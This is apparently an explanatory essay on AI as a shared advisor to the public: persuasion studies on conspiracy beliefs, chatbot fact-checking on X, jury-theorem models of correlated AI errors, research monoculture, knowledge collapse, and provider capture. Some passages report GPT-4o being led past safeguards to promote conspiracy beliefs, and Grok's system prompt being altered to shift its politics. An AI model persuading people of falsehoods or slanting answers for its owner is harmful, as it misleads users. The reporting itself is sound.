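Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than the clash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each town only its own instruction. A town told to hold firm knows that the other was told to give way, so it gets 7 if it obeys and 6 if it doesn't. A town told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to have received either instruction, so it expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 if it obeys and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 if it doesn't. Neither town gains by disobeying as long as the other obeys, which makes this a correlated equilibrium. Each town gets an average of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

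The towns gain because their instructions come from the same source. They would gain even if the mediator knew nothing about the river and chose by rolling a die. People can therefore benefit from coordinating through an AI that is no better informed than they are, but that benefit is no reason to believe what the AI tells them about fluoride or vaccines.

The mediator must also keep part of the signal private. If it announced that both towns should give way, each would see a chance to hold firm and get 7. Both towns need to know how the mediator chooses, and each has to trust that it isn't secretly favouring the other. So they would still need to audit an AI mediator, mainly for fairness.

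### Conspiracy believers who argued with an AI

Researchers can already partly test whether people heed an AI that contradicts them. Conspiracy believers are a good test because many psychologists thought evidence hardly moved them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the model each person's written reasons and told it to argue against the theory as persuasively as it could, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

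*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the three researchers had found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating the correction when it published the notice.

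New data make it unlikely that those errors produced the effect. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments with a total of 2,193 American adults. In the one using the newer GPT-5.2, average belief fell 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points in a control group. Of the people who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% in the control group. A single message from the AI, with no conversation, still reduced belief by 11.8 points.

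In the other experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
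| The AI gives much shorter answers | 13.8 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. The AI without facts still told people that their theory was false, but this had little effect on them. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, though even those with fairly low trust moved 10.7 points further than the control group. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises a related experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which the effect held whether people thought the messages came from an AI or a human.

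These results support Shulman's hope that people will accept unwelcome facts from an AI. They are much weaker evidence for an oracle, because people responded mainly to the arguments rather than to the AI's authority. A tool that laid out the same evidence and let users judge it themselves might work about as well.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend. Participants had signed up for a study, and outside one, believers may never start a conversation with an AI that disagrees with them. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports a similar reduction in belief in antisemitic theories, and *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues) reports one for election denial. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored both papers, so these are not independent replications.

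AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. They found that OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop the standard GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced this effect, and a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. People who rely on an AI are therefore safe only if someone has checked its system prompt.

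Short verdicts may do less good than conversations. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (December 2024) describes an experiment in which a chatbot correctly identified 90% of false headlines. Its assessments did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the chatbot wrongly labelled them as false.

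### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers on X

Shulman suggests that each side could have its own AI and find that the AIs agree. X provides a rough test of this idea, since users there can ask either Grok or Perplexity to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected about 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

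The bots agreed less than Shulman would hope. When both rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false, and in the remaining third they disagreed more mildly. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

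Grok did better in a later version of the study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Across 188 posts, the Grok-3 model agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). But if professionals agree only about three times in five, their verdicts are a poor standard for judging whether an AI is right.

The bots agree more often on clear cases. Wack and Warren sampled requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and had a Perplexity model judge the same posts. The Perplexity model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding claims the Perplexity model could not resolve. This doesn't show that the two have converged since 2025, because the earlier comparison included posts that a bot rated less definitely. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so users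 also get little help in checking its verdicts.

Shulman predicted that an AI trusted by conservatives would tell them things they did not expect to hear, and one finding fits that prediction. Both bots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when the posts came from Republican-leaning accounts, even though Grok's fact-check users leaned Republican. We can't tell from the requests whether those users believed the answers.

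Renault and his colleagues measured belief in a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. But when participants knew which AI had produced the check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity. Grok's provider has changed Grok's system prompt in ways that altered its political answers, so people who distrust Grok have a reason beyond party loyalty.

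## Why a shared source makes errors coincide

A majority vote can be right far more often than the individual voters, as long as they make different mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785, and philosophers call his result the jury theorem. The same mathematics explains how one AI source could make every voter better informed and still make the vote worse.

### How a majority can be right more often than its members

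Suppose a town has 101 judges, ordinary residents who vote on yes-or-no questions such as whether fluoride would reduce tooth decay among local children. The theorem assumes that the judges are competent, meaning that each is right with a probability p above one half. It also assumes that they are independent, so that learning that one judge got a question wrong tells you nothing about whether the others did. For an odd number of judges n, the probability that the majority is right is

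P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. As n grows, P rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below it.

If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three judges is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. On average about 61 of the 101 are right, and the majority errs only when 50 or fewer are right, which rarely happens.

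Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that such theorems assume one alternative is objectively correct. The theorem may therefore not apply to moral questions, such as whether the town has the right to add fluoride.

### What happens when the judges copy an oracle

Now the judges can consult an AI oracle that is right 90% of the time. On each question, each judge copies the oracle with probability c and otherwise relies on her own judgment, so she is right with probability 0.9c + 0.6(1 − c). If c is one half, she is right 75% of the time, a large improvement on the 60% she achieves alone.

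When half the judges copy the oracle, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. If the oracle is right, about 80% of the judges are right, because the half who copied it are right and so are 60% of the rest. If the oracle is wrong, the only judges who are right are 60% of those who didn't copy it, or about 30% of the total. With 101 judges, the chance of a correct majority is then below 1 in 10,000, so the majority almost always errs when the oracle does.

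When the oracle is wrong, each judge is right with probability 0.6(1 − c). If c is above one sixth, this probability is below one half, and the majority is more likely than not to repeat the oracle's mistakes. For judges with accuracy p, the threshold is c = 1 − 1/(2p), so judges who are right 80% of the time could copy up to 37.5% of their answers before reaching it. The oracle's own accuracy does not affect the threshold.

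| How often each judge copies | Accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority when the oracle is wrong | Accuracy of the majority overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 98% | 97.9% |
| 1 time in 20 | 61.5% | 92% | 98.6% |
| 1 time in 6 | 65% | 50% | 95.0% |
| 1 time in 4 | 67.5% | 16% | 91.6% |
| 1 time in 2 | 75% | almost 0% | 90.0% |
| Always | 90% | 0% | 90.0% |

A little copying helps, because it adds correct votes on most questions, and when the oracle is wrong the other judges can still outvote those who copied it. Once the judges copy more than about one answer in ten, the majority does worse than it did without the oracle. A judge has no personal reason to stop there, since her own accuracy improves the more she copies.

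The town would do better to have all 101 judges vote on their own and then add the oracle's answer as extra votes, which uses the oracle's knowledge without losing the judges' own. The ideal weight of a vote is proportional to the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. Those odds are 9 to 1 for the oracle and 1.5 to 1 for a judge, so the oracle's answer should count as about 5.4 judges' votes (ln 9 / ln 1.5). This weighting raises the group's accuracy to almost 99%.

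### When the oracle still wins

This result depends on the numbers, and copying the oracle works better in at least three situations. One is when the judges are worse than a coin toss. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a common intuition about the subject is wrong, the majority of 101 judges is right only 2% of the time, so copying the oracle is far more accurate.

Copying also helps when the oracle is extremely accurate. If it is right 99% of the time and half the judges copy it, the majority's accuracy rises from 98% to 99%. A group of 201 independent judges would still be more accurate than this oracle, at 99.8%.

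The third is when the judges' errors already coincide. Suppose that on one question in five, every judge receives a misleading leaflet and has only a 20% chance of being right, while on the other questions each has a 70% chance. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is wrong on nearly every question with a leaflet, so it is right only 80% of the time, and the oracle is much more accurate.

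A defender of the oracle can reply that real people are always in this third situation. They read the same newspapers, went to the same schools and talk to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept much of this. They see a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions. The leaflet helps to explain it, because whatever informs or misleads voters tends to reach many of them at once. They argue that the theorem's most famous conclusion, that huge groups are infallible, comes from unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable.

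The reply is right that nobody should compare the oracle with 101 perfectly independent judges. But a group can outperform the oracle with far fewer independent sources than it has members. Suppose that the judges believe their newspapers, that the town has five papers with about equal readership, and that each paper is independently right 80% of the time. A majority of the papers, and so of the judges, is right 94% of the time. If everybody switches to the oracle, each judge improves from 80% to 90%, but the majority drops from 94% to 90%. If all five papers copy the same news agency, however, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and switching to the oracle raises that to 90%.

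### Whether several AI systems restore independence

Using several AI systems could solve the problem if they made different mistakes. Suppose three oracles are each right 90% of the time and err independently. Half the judges' answers are still copied, each from one of the three oracles at random. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, as it was before anyone copied. If the three oracles always err on the same questions, the majority's accuracy stays at 90%.

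In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar real systems are, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
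|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Even after accounting for such factors, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Different brand names don't guarantee different mistakes, either. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same answer to 99.87% of those, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models.

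Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to people and machines alike. If an answer key contains a mistake, two models that both give the true answer will be counted as sharing an error. This could explain part of the result for the most accurate models, which make few real errors. The measure also looks at which wrong answer two models pick, so it doesn't directly show how often they are wrong on the same question, which is what matters for a yes-or-no vote.

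Shared errors also make one AI less useful for checking another. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. They overrated models from their own company or family the most.

Models surely agree on factual questions partly because they are converging on the truth. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of yes-or-no questions. But their agreement is much weaker evidence when their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so an answer they agree on is right 99% of the time. If half of each system's errors are shared with the other, both are right on 85% and both are wrong on 5%, so an answer they agree on is right only 94% of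 the time, a modest gain on the 90% that either system achieves alone.

This is a problem for Shulman's proposal, in which voters trust an answer because rival AIs converge on it. It would help to know how often the rivals had agreed on answers that later proved wrong. Grok and Perplexity often disagreed about posts on X, but systems that often disagree may still share many of their errors.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) treats this as a problem for the institutions that use AI. He warns that agreement among many AI agents reviewing scientific work may mean little if they share models, training data and errors. He suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each assessment before the reviewers see one another's.

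### Requests with many good answers

People also ask chatbots for slogans, plans and ideas. These requests have no single right answer, so a shared right answer can't explain why models agree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar pairs of answers were, using software that converts each answer into a list of numbers. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers score 1.

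A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When Jiang and colleagues asked the models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so they score about 0.7 even when their ideas clearly differ, as when one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of pairs in the original data. There is still an effect, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests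 suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers cluster. In the part of the original data that they could examine, 90% of the metaphors for time involved a river. In their own collection from 15 mostly newer models, the share was 81%, and the average similarity between answers from the same model was still about 0.8. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they may write the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up on them because they suspected that most had come from AI. Kim and colleagues cite some evidence from Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

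Similarity scores also don't show which ideas go missing. To look for them, *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared models from eight open families before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The study asked the models for the best solution to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

Chatbot training shifted the models' answers towards technical solutions. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in the large trained versions than in the smaller untrained ones, so a rate of 10% in an untrained model, for example, would correspond to 83% in a large trained one. Alternative economic systems, social or political approaches, and nuclear energy became rarer, although nuclear energy appeared much more often in answers from small, fast commercial models such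 as Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano than in those from the open models. On poverty and homelessness, the trained models' answers included more about basic income and retraining and less about reforming landlordship or pensions.

Some of this narrowing may be an improvement. Many of the prompts asked for the best solution in a single sentence, and a model that follows instructions well should usually name a leading candidate. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure the quality of the topics. They also tested models without web search or information about the user, either of which could change the answers. Still, the eight model families moved in broadly the same direction, so a voter who switched from one to another would probably get much the same options. The loss could be greater for researchers, who make progress partly by pursuing different ideas.

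Users and providers can undo part of the narrowing. In the climate study, asking a model to brainstorm before answering brought back some of the missing topics, and ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, kept more of them. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, its metaphors became more varied by their similarity measures, but they could not show that it produced more distinct ideas.

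### When employers share a ranking

Sharing a source can also do harm where nobody votes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

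They prove that, under two conditions that hold in several standard models of ranking, the algorithm can be just accurate enough that each firm gains by adopting it, whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the next name on the same list. Both firms are then likely to miss a strong candidate whom the algorithm underrates, whereas a separate evaluator would have had another chance to notice her.

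The losses in their examples are small. In one example with three candidates, the firms do about 4% worse. In another common model of ranking, sharing an algorithm does no harm, and an algorithm that is much more accurate than the human evaluators can make both firms better off.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms each choose their own best source of advice, they still get at least half of the greatest total value they could have achieved, however many firms and sources there are (this is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg). The result assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The three call it reassuring, though a loss of half would be serious. The loss can be unlimited if there is no limit on how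 biased the sources can be.

The consequences for applicants may be larger. Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate a market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If all 20 used the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit and would also have been rejected by careful human recruiters, so this figure is an upper limit on the harm from shared errors.

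## What happens to discovery when everyone takes the same advice

The jury theorem is about votes on a fixed question. Researchers also have to find answers that nobody has proposed yet, and a community is better at this when its members try different approaches. A shared AI advisor can quickly spread the best method found so far, but it may lead people to stop looking for a better one.

### Why early agreement can slow discovery

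In 1954, a large study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) used this case to argue for transient diversity, the variety of approaches a community keeps while still searching. Researchers should eventually settle on the best theory, so the variety only has to last until they have tested the alternatives properly.

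David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) had found a similar effect in a simulation where people solved a hard problem partly by copying their most successful contacts. As O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues summarise the result in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, communities that copied more often did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone adopted a fairly good solution before anyone had found a very good one.

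### A simulated research community with an AI advisor

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) adds an AI advisor to this kind of simulation. In its running example, a group of teams develops drugs for a neglected disease. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no choices about its methods, which gives about a million possible strategies (2^20). A formula called an NK landscape scores each strategy. N is the number of choices, and K is the number of other choices that affect how much each one adds to the score. K is 9 in the main results.

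If K were 0, a team could find the best strategy by improving each choice separately. When choices interact, a team that does this can get stuck with a worse one. Suppose a team's strategy is to test a daily pill in city hospitals, and it scores 0.6. Switching to a monthly injection would lower the score to 0.4, and so would moving the trial to village clinics, but making both changes would raise it to 0.9. A team that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.6.

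The simulation has 100 teams, which start with random strategies and have random links to one another. Each team understands only some of the choices, ten in the main version. In every round, a team does one of three things:

- With a probability of 10%, it looks at the teams it is linked to and considers the whole strategy of the most successful one.
- Otherwise, it may ask the AI. The probability of this ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%, depending on the simulation.
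- If it does neither, it tries changing one of the choices it understands, picked at random.

The team keeps the new strategy only if its score improves, but the attempt uses up the round either way.

The AI can advise on ten of the 20 choices, such as how to analyse data. The non-personalized version recommends the current top-scoring team's ten choices to every team, regardless of whether they suit that team's other ten choices, such as how to run a clinical trial.

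How much this matters depends on the problem's modularity, the share of influences on each choice that come from its own half of the problem. When K is 9, ten choices affect each choice's contribution, including the choice itself. At a modularity of 0.8, eight of the ten are in the same half, on average. At a modularity of 1, all ten are, so teams can solve the two halves separately.

Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with communities that had no AI. When modularity was 0.8 or more, the AI reliably improved the final average score, especially if teams used it at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 or less, the benefit was negligible at best, and heavy use did harm. The AI also reduced diversity by 25% on average. Diversity here is the number of choices on which two teams differed, averaged over all pairs and summed over the simulation.

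The loss of diversity was not always harmful. Diversity fell more when the problem split cleanly into parts, but the AI also helped on those problems, because teams were converging on better methods. No team in the model accepts advice that lowers its score, so the AI can only do harm indirectly. Teams may all settle on a good strategy before anyone finds a better one. They also waste rounds on advice that doesn't fit, when they could have discovered something for others to copy.

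AI was more likely to harm the more capable teams in the long run. Teams that understood only five choices kept a small benefit to the end, while teams that understood 15 gained early on but often finished worse off than they would have without AI. A trial that measured only the early results could therefore lead a university to adopt an AI that eventually slows its researchers down.

### Randomized and personalized advice

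Fazelpour and colleagues tested two AI designs meant to keep more diversity. A randomized AI recommends the choices of a team picked at random from the top ten. A personalized AI looks at the asking team's strategy and recommends the one change, among the ten choices it covers, that would raise the team's score most.

| AI | When the problem splits completely | When the halves are closely linked | Effect on diversity |
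|---|---|---|---|
| Non-personalized | Helps, but less as use rises | No benefit, or harm with heavy use | Falls |
| Randomized | Helps even with heavy use | No benefit, or harm with heavy use | Falls |
| Personalized | Helps slightly less than the randomized AI | Helps substantially | Stays level or rises slightly when use is low |

Fazelpour and colleagues think the randomized AI's success on problems that split cleanly gives some support to having several different AI models. By the same reasoning, several models would help little with more tangled problems if they all ignored the user's circumstances.

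The personalized AI is highly idealized. It has access to all 20 of a team's choices and to the true effect of every change it considers, before anyone has tried that change. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did slightly worse but showed the same pattern. Real researchers would also have to write down a great deal that they know only from practice before an AI could use it.

The simulated teams are also idealized, because they see immediately whether advice has improved their score. A real team might follow bad advice for years, or prefer an AI that agrees with its opinions, which is a different kind of personalization. Real advisors could therefore do more harm than the simulated ones.

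In the earlier model by O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, personalization helped only when teams rarely asked the AI. In one version with frequent use, the community did best when only half the teams had AI. The benefit of personalized advice thus depends on details of the model, and researchers who work without AI may be useful even to those who rely on it.

### How AI has affected research topics so far

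Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for narrowing in 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI. To measure how wide a range of research a sample of papers covered, they converted the papers into lists of numbers, as Jiang and colleagues did with chatbots' answers.

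Samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. But scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. They have good personal reasons to use AI even if their field suffers, like the judges who gain by copying an oracle.

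The study compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't show that AI has narrowed science as a whole. Most of the data comes from before chatbots, when scientists mainly used older methods such as neural networks for recognising images. The results for generative AI are similar so far, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

The likely cause also differs from the one in the simulation. Scientists seem to have moved towards questions that AI could handle, without a shared advisor telling them to. AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data, whereas a topic's popularity and funding priority had almost no relation to AI use.

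Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) had warned of something like this. As Fazelpour and colleagues explain, Messeri and Crockett distinguish monocultures of knowers, where scientists have similar standpoints, from monocultures of knowing, where scientists work in similar ways. In a monoculture of knowing, researchers may think they are exploring every possible explanation when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. Two laboratories that used AI from different companies could both make this mistake, so having more providers would not necessarily prevent it.

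### When AI learns from people who learned from AI

The simulated AI passes on whatever works best at the moment. A real model also learns from its users, because developers retrain it on text and feedback from people who used earlier versions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could leave a whole population with false beliefs that later evidence hardly changes.

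In the model, an AI and its users estimate an unknown number, such as the average number of decayed teeth among a town's children. Each user keeps making imperfect measurements and combines them with the AI's latest estimate. The AI updates its own estimate using theirs. The trust level λ₁ sets how much of a user's stated confidence the AI accepts, and λ₂ sets how much of the AI's confidence each user accepts.

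The result depends on users treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates. Suppose there are 100 users, and the AI's trust in each user and each user's trust in the AI are both 0.2. If each user starts with one unit of confidence, the AI receives 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each user then gets 20 × 0.2 = 4 units back. Nobody has learned anything new, but users now have four times as much confidence in the same evidence. After ten round trips, the first measurements are counted about a million times, and new ones make almost no difference.

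With N − 1 users, each round trip multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two trust levels. Qiu and colleagues prove that the users eventually reach the truth if this factor is 1 or less and never do if it is above 1. With 100 users, the factor is above 1 whenever both trust levels are above 0.1.

If users knew how much of the AI's estimate came from themselves, they could discount that part, and the loop would no longer inflate their confidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, so a chatbot with millions of users doesn't automatically meet the condition. Their model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns independently of people. The theorem doesn't show how wrong the final answer will be. If many users' early errors were independent, they would largely cancel out, and the group might settle on an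 answer close to the truth.

Qiu and colleagues then had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about topics such as population decline. The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarised the group's views. On all four topics, the group moved close to one end of the range of opinion. But the instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

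The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. On morality, politics and religion, the ideas in users' messages became less varied over time with GPT-4 but more varied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches to a newer version that they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety showed a decline after a switch, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain what caused the drops, which may also reflect people using the chatbot for different tasks rather than changing their beliefs.

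*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that how quickly an AI retrains can also matter. People in the model receive evidence once, at the start, and then keep averaging the beliefs of those around them with the AI's answer. Members of a majority group listen mostly to one another, which can give their beliefs too much weight. An AI that retrains quickly learns this distortion and feeds it back. If retraining is fast enough and the developer doesn't know exactly who listens to whom, the developer can't choose training data that reliably improves on having no AI and leaves any room for error. Slower retraining makes such choices possible.

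The paper also compares one global AI with several local ones, each trained on people who know about a particular topic. The local systems improve learning in every version of the model, and replacing them with one global system makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate. This result supports having many sources, but it depends partly on assuming that each local system learns from informed people and mainly influences its own group. People in the model also gather no new evidence after the start, so they cannot discover that the AI has misled them.

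### When people stop producing new knowledge

An AI might also give each person excellent advice and still leave society knowing less. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug to get her own system working. If she explains the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, many others can use it. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she saves the effort but has nothing to write up.

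In their model, people need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Learning produces both, but people do it for the specific knowledge, because each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her own decisions. AI supplies specific knowledge, so people make less effort to learn. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes:

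1/X_next = 1/(X + λ · I · e) + Σ²

X is the precision of general knowledge now, and X_next its precision in the next period. I is the number of people who pool what they learn, e is the effort each of them makes, λ is how much general knowledge their effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. A more accurate AI lowers e, which lowers X_next.

Whether this leads to a trap depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. Suppose general knowledge is already scarce and then falls to a quarter of that level. The effort needed to maintain it falls to about a sixteenth, and the reward for effort falls by half. If the elasticity is 2, effort falls to a quarter, a smaller drop than in the effort needed, so knowledge can recover. If the elasticity is 5, effort falls to 1/32, a larger drop than in the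 effort needed, and knowledge keeps declining towards zero.

When the elasticity is above 4, a community with enough knowledge can escape the trap if AI is not too accurate. Once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, general knowledge collapses however much the community started with. Below 4, there is no trap, but better AI still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, a moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but a very accurate one eventually makes them worse off, because specific knowledge is useless in the model without general knowledge.

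The complete collapse depends on the assumption that only people create general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI create some as well, knowledge settles at a low level instead of disappearing. They acknowledge that AI already creates such knowledge in areas where software can check the results, such as games, algorithms and formal proofs. A collapse is therefore much less plausible in mathematics than in fields where testing an idea takes years. If AI could fully replace human discovery, knowledge would not necessarily decline when people put in less effort.

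*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) also objects that nobody has measured the elasticity the trap depends on. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people never work alongside younger ones. She argues that including this overlap would change the model's conclusions about when knowledge is stable.

Some evidence suggests that people share less knowledge when they can ask an AI. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% drop in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the site's decline to people taking their questions to generative AI. This fits the model, but some of the missing questions probably already had answers on the site, so the loss of new knowledge may be smaller than 25%.

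A collapse can happen even if people use different AIs. In the model, each person receives separate advice about their own situation, and that advice could come from any number of providers. More competition between oracles would therefore not solve the problem, though tools that leave people some of the work might help.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider having a regulator add random errors to AI advice so that people keep learning for themselves. If knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first block the advice until knowledge recovered. In medicine, this would mean deliberately giving patients worse advice, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls the remedy politically infeasible. In the model, pooling more of what people discover always makes them better off. For example, a coding assistant could offer to publish the solution whenever an engineer solves a new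 problem.

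## How companies can bend the advice their AI gives

The AI advisors in these models make mistakes, but nobody profits from those mistakes. A real chatbot belongs to a company that has products to sell, laws it wants passed or blocked, and sometimes an owner with strong political opinions. Capture happens when whoever controls an advisor bends its answers toward their own interests.

Many wrong or slanted answers have other causes. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 12% of chatbot responses to questions about voting in US elections could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late. This is plain error, since Meta gains nothing if people miss the vote.

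A model can also have a bias that its provider never wanted. In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six models political questions and had a reporter score their 30-word answers. One was Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, 50% of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments and 3% gave only right-leaning ones.

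Other providers announce a slant, as a party newspaper does. When xAI released a new version of Grok in February 2026, its founder, Elon Musk, presented it as an alternative to "woke and sanctimonious" rivals, as Newsmax's *Musk* (2026) reports. Readers can allow for a slant if they know about it. But an xAI spokesperson also told Fox News that the company had engineered Grok for "maximum truth" (*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*), and people who believe that will see no reason to correct for a slant.

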